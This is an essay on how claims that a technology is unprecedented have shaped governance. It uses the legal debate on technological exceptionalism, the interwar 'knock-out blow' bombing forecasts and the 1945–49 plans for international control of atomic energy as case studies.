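# How claims that a technology is unprecedented have shaped past governance decisions

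## What it means to call a technology unprecedented

A novelty claim is a statement that a technology is unlike anything before it, used as a reason for or against a rule. President Harry Truman made one on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when he called atomic energy a force "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas" in a message to Congress (Truman Library, 1945). Others have made similar claims about bomber aircraft, nuclear reactors, recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, the internet and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Governments have often acted on these claims. A government that accepts one has less reason to look at how earlier technologies turned out, so it matters exactly what the claim asserts and whether it is right.

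### Four things the word can mean

People who call a technology "unprecedented" may mean at least four different things. The first is that it works by a physical or biological process that nobody has put to use before. The second is that it can do more harm or good than any earlier device could. The third is that it acts or spreads faster, which leaves people less time to respond. The fourth is that existing rules, courts and agencies cannot cope with it. Truman's message contains all four claims, which is one reason it is a useful example.

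A technology can be new in its mechanism, its scale, its speed or the legal questions it raises, and it can be new in one of these ways without the others. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) mentions in passing a civilian drone that hovers day after day over a neighbour's garden. Its propellers work on old principles, the harm is small and nothing about it is especially fast. It is new only in the legal question it raises, because landing the drone on the neighbour's lawn is trespass under American law, but courts have not settled how far up a landowner's rights extend against drones. A drone with a new kind of motor, flown over its owner's own lawn, would be new only in mechanism. Ten thousand ordinary drones under a permit that already covers them would be new only in scale. A model twice as fast as any before it would be new in speed, and an ordinary speed limit might deal with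 it.

Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others. A physicist can show that a weapon rests on new physics without showing that treaties or inspectors cannot handle it. People often conflate the two in public argument.

### What people want from the claim

People claim that a technology is unprecedented in order to get something, often a new agency. Truman asked for an Atomic Energy Commission, and Crootof and Ard list more recent proposals for new agencies, including a federal robotics commission and an "FDA for algorithms", named after the American food and drug regulator. People may also want secrecy, as Truman did when he asked for security regulations over atomic information, with penalties. They may want a pause in research, as molecular biologists did in 1974, or exemption from rules that bind everyone else. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*,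 cites the usual example of an exemption, Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act of 1996, which largely frees internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

Developers and critics both argue that a technology is new when it suits them, and drop the argument when it doesn't. Jones describes a workshop in Washington in January 2016 on policy for autonomous systems, where the unspoken question was whether driverless cars were new. Industry representatives explained that manufacturers already sold cars with cruise control and automatic parking. Others talked about the workforce, insurance, city planning and privacy. Everyone seemed to understand that if the cars were not new, they needed no new rules. In other settings, developers say the opposite, that a technology is too innovative to regulate in advance. Crootof and Ard give the example of a ride-sharing company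 whose lawyer presents it as a mere "data company", although it plainly provides transport and many transport rules already exist.

Critics of a technology also call it unprecedented. In 1967 the privacy scholar Alan Westin listed many surveillance devices, including miniature cameras, beepers smaller than a quarter and a "radio pill" that transmitted from inside the body. Jones treats this list as part of a wider effort to persuade the public and lawmakers that new information technologies posed new threats and needed new laws.

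### Comparisons and base rates

Calling a technology unprecedented means rejecting some analogy, a comparison with an earlier case that people use to predict what the technology will do or to decide how to treat it. Lawyers depend on analogies. In 1916, a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also covered a car. A car serves the same purpose as a wagon but moves by other means, and the court held that the statute did not cover it.

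Whether a technology is unprecedented often has no simple yes-or-no answer. In 2014 the United States Supreme Court considered Aereo, a company that rented small antennas to subscribers so that they could record broadcast television and watch it over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a digital recorder, both lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and found that it infringed copyright. The dissenters thought it resembled a copy shop that hands its customers a library card. Crootof and Ard point out that in such disputes, asking *which* analogy fits best will lead to some existing law, while asking whether *any* analogy fits will make new law look necessary, because each candidate lacks something. People who call a technology unprecedented are asking the second question, and because no analogy is complete, the answer will nearly always be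 no.

People still compare a technology to other things when it has a reputation for being new. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI, from a tool to an alien, and treats each as more or less suitable for a given purpose rather than simply right or wrong.

A more disciplined way to predict from the past is to assign a new case to a set of past cases, called a reference class, and check how often an outcome occurred within it, called the base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, explains both through a forecast that he and his colleagues got wrong. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.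 He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the rest, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and the ministry never used the book.

The team's first guess was an inside view, a prediction from the details of the case at hand, here the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's figures gave the outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases. Kahneman warns that those figures matched the outcome so closely by luck, and Fox was working from memory. The argument for the outside view is only that it shows roughly where the answer lies and may reveal that the inside view is far off. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*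 (2013) describes the formal version, reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it, without trying to foresee the particular events that will help or hinder it.

A technology that really is unprecedented has no similar cases to learn from, as *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) points out about unique projects in its account of "uniqueness bias". But according to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Their feeling that a technology is unprecedented is therefore weak evidence that it is.

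The outside view also has a limit. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that it helps most with projects that an organisation or a locality has never attempted, but *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that a method built on precedent may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all of it. The two statements are compatible because a project can be new to its planner without being new to the world. A power company's first reactor is new to the company, while the first fission bomb was arguably new to the world, at least as a weapon. This literature also grew up around construction costs and timetables, where past cases are plentiful. A government facing an alarming technology may have only a handful of past cases, and people will disagree about which ones belong in the class. A nuclear plant could be classed as a large building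 project, a power station or a relative of the bomb, and each choice gives a different base rate.

### The dispute over exceptionalism

Legal scholars have debated the same question under the name of technological exceptionalism, the position that a technology differs enough from others to need its own law or institutions. The debate began with the internet. In 1996 Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that a course on the subject made as much sense as a course on "the law of the horse". He argued that although many cases involve horse sales, kicks or veterinary care, students learn more by studying contract and tort.

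In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) defends a moderate exceptionalism, under which a technology is exceptional when its arrival in the mainstream requires systematic change to law or legal institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. This test is stricter than asking whether legislatures have passed a law about the technology, which dozens of American states had already done for robots, but it does not require a realm beyond the reach of any existing legal system, as some early writers on the internet did. The railway may qualify, because it hastened the spread of negligence as the measure of liability, and so may radio, which led to its own federal commission.

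Calo thinks robots will qualify too, for three reasons. They combine the free flow of data with the capacity for physical harm. They behave in ways that nobody can fully anticipate, so they may injure someone without anyone having intended or foreseen it. And people respond to them as social beings; one soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. Calo's claim is almost entirely about law and depends little on any new mechanism. He expects robotics to advance mostly by solving known problems and cutting costs, and he regards even the internet's cheap connection of everyone to everyone as a largely quantitative change from post and telephone.

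Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replies that technologies have no "essential qualities" for law to respond to, because what seems essential depends on how people use them. In 1991 an observer might have picked out the internet's anonymity and the ease with which it crossed borders. By 1999 worries about filtering and surveillance had displaced that view, and some years later the internet's most prominent feature seemed to be that it made organising easy. Balkin argues that lawyers notice physical harm in robots because judges and Congress had earlier limited liability for the economic harms of software, and that a different feature would have looked new if the law had been different.

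Jones goes further and tries to refute exceptionalism. If a technology's attributes drive legal change, Jones reasons, the same sequence should appear wherever the technology arrives: it strains the social order, existing law falls short, and the law changes to fit. History does not consistently follow that sequence. Bi Sheng had movable type in China some four hundred years before Gutenberg, but woodblocks dominated Chinese printing until the nineteenth century. In Europe, printers soon obtained local privileges, but copyright statutes took centuries. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published their article on the right to privacy in 1890, when a Kodak camera cost $25 and each roll another $10 to develop, about twenty years before photography became a mass pursuit. Jones concludes that no technology has ever been exceptional and that people construct novelty, for political reasons among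 others.

That is strong evidence against the idea that a technology dictates one particular legal response. It is weaker evidence against Calo's definition, because two countries may respond to the same invention differently and both still have to change their institutions to do so. Jones tests information and communication technologies, and the results might differ for a weapon that can destroy a city.

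*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives an earlier and more useful account of when the claim about law is likely to be true. It traces legal problems to technologies that let people do new things. The electric can opener didn't change the law, but in vitro fertilisation did, because it separated the woman who supplies the egg from the woman who bears the child, and a rule that gave custody to the "mother" no longer had a single meaning. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, an appeal court ordered joint control, and the state's supreme court held that they were neither persons nor property. Bennett Moses sorts such problems into four types, which are a need for special rules, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules whose reason has disappeared. But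 many new technologies cause none of these problems. Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

Crootof and Ard propose studying the legal uncertainty a technology creates instead of asking whether it is exceptional. They distinguish three kinds, all of which arise when a self-driving car is subject to a speed limit written for human drivers. The first is whether the limit applies to the car at all. The second is whether it should apply, which depends on its purpose. A limit meant to allow for slow human reactions may not suit the car, but one meant to save fuel still would. The third is who should decide, since courts cannot make general law, legislatures lack technical expertise, and road safety agencies know little about robots. Any technology can raise such questions, they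 argue, and lawyers who start afresh with each invention keep solving the same problems. They accept that in rare cases the whole regulatory regime needs rethinking, which is close to what Calo means by exceptional. Their remaining disagreement with Calo is mostly about whether to start from the technology or from the law.

### Four questions for each case

This dispute is about whether the law is adequate, and it doesn't settle whether the people who called a technology unprecedented were right about what it would do. Judging that requires cases old enough to have an outcome, and the same four questions about each. What did people say was new, and in which of the four senses? Which comparison did they reject? What did governments or scientists then decide? Which of the predictions came true?

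It is hard to judge a claim that a technology is unprecedented by whether the forecasts based on it came true. A forecast of disaster may fail because it was foolish, or because people believed it and took precautions. A forecast may also come true for reasons unrelated to the technology's novelty. It therefore helps to record what forecasters expected both with and without the proposed rule, where they said so, and whether the precedent they rejected would have led them to a better forecast.

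## The bomber between the wars, 1919 to 1940

Between the world wars, many people in Britain expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow", an air attack on London that might end the war within days. As the historian Brett Holman describes the theory in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a huge fleet of bombers would attack with high explosive, incendiary bombs and poison gas when war was declared, or even before. The attack would kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people, wreck essential services and cause mass panic, forcing the government to surrender. Nobody had ever fought such a war, so if the theory was right, people could learn very little about the next war from earlier ones.

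### Why earlier wars seemed useless as a guide

The Italian officer Giulio Douhet (1921) gave the fullest argument for this view in *The Command of the Air*. He wrote that "clinging to the past will teach us nothing useful for the future". Until 1918, he reasoned, an army had to break through the enemy's lines to reach the country behind them, and every improvement in firearms made the lines harder to break. Aircraft could fly over those lines, and he argued that the defender could not know which city they would attack. Protecting twenty cities would therefore take a force as large as the attacker's at each one, or twenty times as many planes. He concluded that the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's aircraft at their bases and factories first, and that whoever managed this could then bomb until the other side's civilians gave up.

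Douhet still reasoned from the past when it suited him. He modelled command of the air on command of the sea, and he extrapolated from the Austro-Hungarian raids on Treviso, near Venice. Aircraft dropped about 75 tons of bombs there in 32 attacks over two and a half years. He thought the same weight dropped in a single day would have destroyed the town and killed nearly everyone in it. The first raids killed 30 civilians and wounded 50, and the population then left. Douhet may have been right that only the slow pace of the bombing saved them, but no air force had yet tested the idea.

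The best-known British statement of the theory came from Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, who told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he argued that bombers could reach any town near an aerodrome within five minutes of the start of a war. Defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, much of it perhaps in cloud, to stop them. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

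When Baldwin turned to remedies, though, he relied on precedent. Britain had protested when its enemies first used gas and bombed towns, but had soon done both itself. From this he inferred that no ban on bombing would survive a war. Near the end of the same speech, he mentioned three "inhuman" inventions that were proposed for use in the last war but never used, which somewhat weakens his inference.

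Politicians drew opposite policies from Baldwin's phrase. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which neither side questioned the prediction. Baldwin treated it as a reason to match other countries' air forces, while the Labour opposition treated it as proof that air armaments were futile.

There was some reason to doubt Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through. Alexander writes in *‘Despised and Neglected’?* that in 1917 the army put London's guns, searchlights, observers and fighters under one commander. On 19 May 1918 these defences shot down six German bombers, and the night raids stopped. The Royal Air Force kept the system and practised with it. In the 1928 exercises only nine of 57 daytime raids evaded the defenders, and in 1931 fighters intercepted 83 percent of day raids on London and 46 percent of night raids. Alexander calls Baldwin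 disingenuous and suggests that "some bombers" would have been more accurate. But intercepting a raid in an exercise is very different from shooting it down, and Holman thinks exercises in the early 1930s seemed to confirm how hard interception was. Baldwin exaggerated a real difficulty and left out the only experience that bore directly on it, that of Britain's own air defences.

### How officials arrived at two million casualties

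Civil servants had to use the theory to estimate how many hospital beds and graves would be needed. They multiplied the expected tons of bombs per day by the casualties per ton and the number of days.

The casualty rate came from only eighteen German aeroplane raids on London, in 1917 and 1918. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, reports that the two day raids caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs and the sixteen night raids caused 52. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, rounded the night figure to fifty and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

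Even the night figure was unreliable, as Titmuss explains in *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons, but a later official history put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. More than 40 percent of the casualties came from two raids, and a disaster at one printing works accounted for 123. British anti-aircraft shells had caused another 130, and a rush for a shelter had caused 28. Excluding the shell and shelter casualties and using the later tonnage gives a rate of about 38 per ton. The Air Staff also assumed the rate would stay constant, although it was bound to fall as people died or left the city. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments still used the figure of fifty but no longer knew where it had come from.

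In 1938 the Home Office raised its casualty estimate to 72 people per ton of bombs, after reports that 42 tons dropped on Barcelona that March had caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The department arbitrarily divided the other 2,000 equally between seriously and slightly injured, which gave 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured per ton.

The expected tonnage rose much faster. The worst German raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons of bombs. The official estimate was 75 tons a day in 1922, 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937. By March 1939 it was 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, and planners also allowed for as much as 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. The Air Staff calculated the 1937 figure by starting from 1,710 German bombers with a combined capacity of 2,250 tons a day, taking off a third for attacks on France, and making further deductions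 for weather, defences and breakdowns. This was an inside view, built from the details of the case, and there was no record to check it against because no air force had ever kept up such a campaign.

In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman puts the official estimates together. He counts only the dead and seriously injured, 48 per ton, and assumes a war of 60 days, with 3,500 tons on the first day and 700 on each day after it:

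(3,500 + 59 × 700) × 48 ≈ 2.15 million casualties

That is 168,000 casualties on the first day and 33,600 on each later day, half of them deaths. Holman concedes that he used the most pessimistic casualty rate and that 700 tons a day for 60 days may be too high. But officials had reached a similar total. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, while estimating the cost of compensation, assumed that 60 days of attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties per ton, that works out to 600 tons a day.

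### What the bombers did

The German air force did not begin its mass attacks on London until September 1940. It killed nearly 6,000 Londoners that month, according to Emmens in *Preparing For The Worst*. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* records that enemy action killed 62,464 civilians in Great Britain during the whole war and seriously injured about 86,000. Holman calculates that a knock-out blow would kill or seriously injure about 1.1 million people in its first month, roughly seventy times the actual number for September 1940, the worst month of the war.

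Both main inputs to the forecast were too high. Planners expected close to 10,000 tons of bombs on London in the first fortnight, but German aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war. Planners also expected 50 to 72 casualties per ton, but in 1940 and 1941 each ton that fell on London and other large cities caused between 15 and 20. Titmuss thinks the casualty rate caused most of the forecast's error. The tonnage estimate looks at least as wrong, because 60 days at the expected rate comes to about 45,000 tons, more than four times what aircraft dropped on London in over five years.

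More accurate casualty rates were available. First World War raids on Britain as a whole had caused sixteen casualties per ton, almost exactly London's rate in early 1941. The match is partly luck, since the national figure included bombs that fell on thinly populated places. But around mid-1939 the Home Office also received figures for nearly all the bombing of Barcelona, a dense city, which gave 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not establish which officials saw them. The planners had said that little could be learned from earlier wars, but they took their most important number from a small and unusually deadly part of one war's record.

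The forecasts of panic rested on even less evidence. Winston Churchill told the Commons in 1934 that three or four million people would flee London, and spoke of "immense, unprecedented difficulties". In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists advised the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on official estimates meant three to four million cases in six months. Titmuss, who went through thousands of government papers, found little basis for this fear except instinct. Some officials pointed to the 100,000 or more Londoners who had sheltered in underground stations night after night in the winter of 1917–18, but taking shelter during an air raid is weak evidence of panic. When the bombing came, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were empty, according to The Spectator (1950), and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities.

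The planners did underestimate how many people would lose their homes. On average, a ton of high explosive on a large city destroyed ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian they killed, the bombers drove 35 out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. Titmuss argues that visions of mass death had obscured this less dramatic problem.

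### What governments decided

Some governments tried to abolish the bomber. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces proposals for international control of aviation from Britain in the 1920s to their peak at the League of Nations disarmament conference, which met in Geneva from 1932. Abolishing air forces alone would have left the world at the mercy of whichever country had the most airliners, because anyone could turn a civil aircraft into a military one by putting weapons on it, as the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation’s Proposals* (1932) points out. Supporters of control therefore wanted an international body to regulate or even own civil aviation, and many also wanted an international air force that would bomb any aggressor. After 1945, campaigners reused much of this scheme for atomic energy.

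Britain's plan was more cautious. In March 1933 Baldwin repeated in the Commons that control must not hamper the development of civil flying (Hansard, 1933), and three days later the British delegation submitted the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933). The draft would have banned bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions" (Wairarapa Daily Times, *Disarmament*, 1933) and limited most military aeroplanes to three tons unladen. A permanent commission would have drawn up a plan to abolish military aircraft, provided that civil aircraft could be supervised effectively. The exception for police bombing suited Britain, which had replaced army divisions in Iraq with RAF squadrons. Germany walked out of the conference that October. In Holman's view, few countries could even contemplate giving up so much sovereignty.

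Britain built bombers, but also more fighters than Baldwin's speech would suggest. In 1923 the head of the RAF, Hugh Trenchard, proposed 39 bomber squadrons and 13 fighter squadrons for home defence. His commanders persuaded him to change this to 35 and 17. The 1934 expansion plan raised the numbers to 41 and 28. In late 1937 a review by the defence minister Thomas Inskip gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, because matching the German air force had become too expensive.

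Radar then removed much of the difficulty Baldwin had described. Before radar, defenders usually detected raiders only as they crossed the coast, which by the late 1930s was about ten minutes' flying time from London. From 1939 a chain of radar stations could detect them up to 120 miles out to sea, which gave the fighters 30 to 40 minutes' warning. Fear of the bomber had led the Air Ministry to look into death rays, and British scientists came upon radar during that work.

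Britain's Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between one million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The government planned to set aside 750,000, and by 1940 it had issued about 38 million gas masks against a gas attack that never came. It also organised the evacuation of the cities, but the first official evacuation moved only 45 percent of the people expected. In 1931, a committee had feared a stampede so much that it suggested a police cordon around London.

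Insurance is a clear case of a government setting a precedent aside. In October 1936, Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided to refuse war risks. The state had run its own scheme at a profit during the First World War, but ministers did not think this was a guide to the future. In April 1937, the Cabinet concluded that insurance against air attack was impossible. A committee then estimated £550 million of damage in the first three weeks of a war. The government eventually covered household belongings, and claims for these came to £86 million by the end of 1945.

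It is harder to establish how far fear of bombing influenced the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Alexander quotes one historian's view that belief in the German air force's strength was probably the most important single cause of appeasement. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London". Both judgments were made after the event. Ministers also thought Britain was economically and militarily weak, and recent air defence exercises had gone badly. Fear of the bomber surely weighed on them, but this evidence cannot show that they would have fought if they had not feared it.

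### Bad forecast or early forecast?

One reading is that the claim misled policymakers. Whatever it contributed to Munich, it also shifted military spending toward the air force. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, cut officials' recommended spending on the navy by 60 percent and on the army by half, and nearly doubled the RAF's share. Alexander argues that a stronger expeditionary force would have made the French defeat of 1940 less likely, and that without that defeat there would have been no Battle of Britain.

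The other reading is that the precautions were sensible and the forecast was only premature. By 1945 bombers were destroying whole cities, and the Allied raids on Dresden that February killed about 30,000 people. Holman is not sure a knock-out blow would have failed in September 1939, before civilians and rescue services had learned to cope, though he doubts it would have forced Britain out of the war. Precautions also explain some of the gap between forecast and outcome, because people who moved even a few miles from the centre of London were much safer. They cannot explain most of it, because the national rate in the First World War, when Britain had far fewer shelters and no mass evacuation, was no higher than London's in 1941.

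The second reading is right about the destruction, but the theory also predicted that bombing would make a country surrender within days or weeks, and Germany fought on for nearly three months after Dresden. The precautions did not depend on the inflated casualty rate. At the old national rate of sixteen casualties per ton, the same 60 days of bombing would still have produced about 700,000 casualties, ample reason to build shelters and move children out of London. Overestimating the tonnage was the more damaging mistake, because it made Germany look able to win a war from the air in 1938. Whether it could do so depended on German aircraft, bases and plans, and had little to do with the novelty of bombing. The Germans had built their bombers mainly to support their army. In 1940, even with France and the Low Countries in German hands, they dropped far less on London than British planners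 had expected them to drop from bases in Germany.

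## The atomic bomb and the plans to control it, 1945 to 1949

On 6 August 1945, a single American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. Interwar writers had expected such destruction to require a fleet of aircraft. Within weeks, American officials were arguing that earlier weapons offered no guide to dealing with this one. The United States remained the only country with atomic bombs until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. In those four years, the American government gave itself a monopoly of atomic energy at home and proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere. The proposal's urgency depended on how long the American lead would last, which nearly every expert overestimated.

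### The comparison with poison gas

In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (11 September 1945), Henry Stimson argued that the atomic bomb was the first step in a new human control over nature, "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts". If it were only a more devastating weapon, he wrote, the United States could treat it as it had treated poison gas, by keeping its methods secret, staying ahead of its rivals and counting on international caution to keep the weapon out of use.

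Stimson therefore proposed that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly and soon, with British backing, rather than through an international conference. The United States might offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and might also lock away the bombs it already had if all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson expected that if the Americans went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would distrust them more and work harder on a bomb of their own. He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build one than about whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

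Stimson gave almost no reason why the restraint that had worked for gas would fail for the bomb. Instead of that precedent, he relied on what he called the chief lesson of a long life, that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. That lesson is also an inference from past cases, and dealings between individuals are a worse guide to Soviet policy than the history of gas.

Three months earlier, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had used the gas comparison for a different purpose, to argue that Americans would accept building an atomic bomb and then renouncing it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) pointed out that the United States had large stocks of gas and did not use them, and that polls showed the public opposed using gas even to shorten the war with Japan. The scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on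 a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Their claim of novelty was narrower than Stimson's. They wrote that the only reason to treat nuclear power differently from the rest of physics was its potential for political pressure in peace and sudden destruction in war.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Stimson may never have read the report.

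### A government monopoly at home

President Truman's message to Congress of 3 October followed Stimson's memorandum closely. Both men wrote that they could no longer rely on "the slow progress of time". According to the text at the Truman Library, Truman also wanted a new commission to take over all government-owned ore deposits, stockpiles and atomic plants, with the power to compel private owners to sell it their minerals. Nobody could produce, use, import or export the materials of atomic energy except on its terms. Truman admitted that these measures might seem drastic, but said they were justified because the discovery involved natural forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". He did suggest that it might one day prove more revolutionary than the wheel or the steam engine, but Congress could not learn from either comparison how to regulate it.

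Congress spent most of a year deciding who should hold these powers. The army backed one bill, and many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied for civilian control. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, and opinion moved towards secrecy and a larger military role. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, may have been the source of those reports.

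The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy but kept the secrecy around it. The act made the government the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also created a category called "restricted data" for information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Restricted data were secret from the moment they existed, without an official having to classify them as ordinary rules required, and stayed secret until the commission released them. This applied even if a scientist with no government connection had worked them out alone. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Someone who disclosed it intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

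The act came too late to protect much of the important information. Truman had told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known, and Soviet agents had obtained details of the bomb project during the war. In August 1945 the American government had published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, with Groves's support. Groves wanted to justify the project's cost and to set the limit on what anyone could say publicly, and he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

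Secrecy hampered Americans and their allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely ended technical cooperation with Britain, a partner in the wartime project, and Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. American war planners could not find out how many bombs their own country had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 plan that called for 196 bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

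### Three plans for international control

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada agreed to seek international control of the bomb. They gave three reasons: it was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", there was no adequate military defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that ran dams and power stations. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the science and wrote much of their report.

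In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) explain why they unanimously rejected the obvious precedent they had started from, a treaty outlawing the weapon and enforced by inspectors. Much of the process of making nuclear fuel for power is the same as that of making explosive for bombs. If every country could run its own fuel plants, only good faith would stop it from using them to make weapons. Its neighbours would suspect it of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a motive to cheat first.

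The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspections could not keep countries from secretly building atomic bombs. Inspectors cannot look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, so the inspecting agency would need to know as much as the people it policed. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Able scientists would not want a career in auditing, and foreigners who questioned a country's engineers and tracked its students' movements would cause constant friction.

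Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could operate only the safer reactors, under licence. Inspection would become much easier, because a country that ran its own uranium mine or separation plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever its stated purpose.

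*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, also dealt with the possible collapse of the scheme. The authority would spread its plants among countries to maintain a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would still have similar plants on theirs, and the consultants thought the aggressor would need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. The United States would hand over its ore, factories and weapons knowledge in stages. It could keep making bombs until a later stage that the consultants did not specify.

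*Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) traces the plan back to interwar proposals for international control of aviation. The consultants looked for "helpful analogies" in other international bodies, and they suggested that the United Nations could oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The authority also somewhat resembled Lilienthal's corporation, which controlled a resource by owning and developing it. The most radical proposal of the period was therefore largely a combination of existing ideas, but it was new in how much sovereignty countries would have to give up.

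Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He left mining and refining to private companies. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack, and removed the great powers' right to veto it in the Security Council. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The United States would give up little at that stage, so it could collect the results and then withdraw.

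Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He told the delegates they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He then argued from precedent that the terror created by weapons "has never stopped man from employing them". Gas in the Second World War is at least a partial exception, since the main powers held large stocks but did not use them against each other in battle.

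Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty of the kind the consultants had rejected. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The plan resembled the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, but it also banned manufacture.

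The two proposals put the risk on different countries. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had any reliable way to check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs.

### Why agreement failed

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and talks continued until November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress.

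Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to prevent agreement. One was the order of concessions. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their scientific progress and their uranium, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before he decided whether to continue. Another cause was the conflict between openness and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the Americans the location of everything of military value in the Soviet Union. It is hard to think of a level of inspection that both governments would have accepted.

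Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In Washington, many officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

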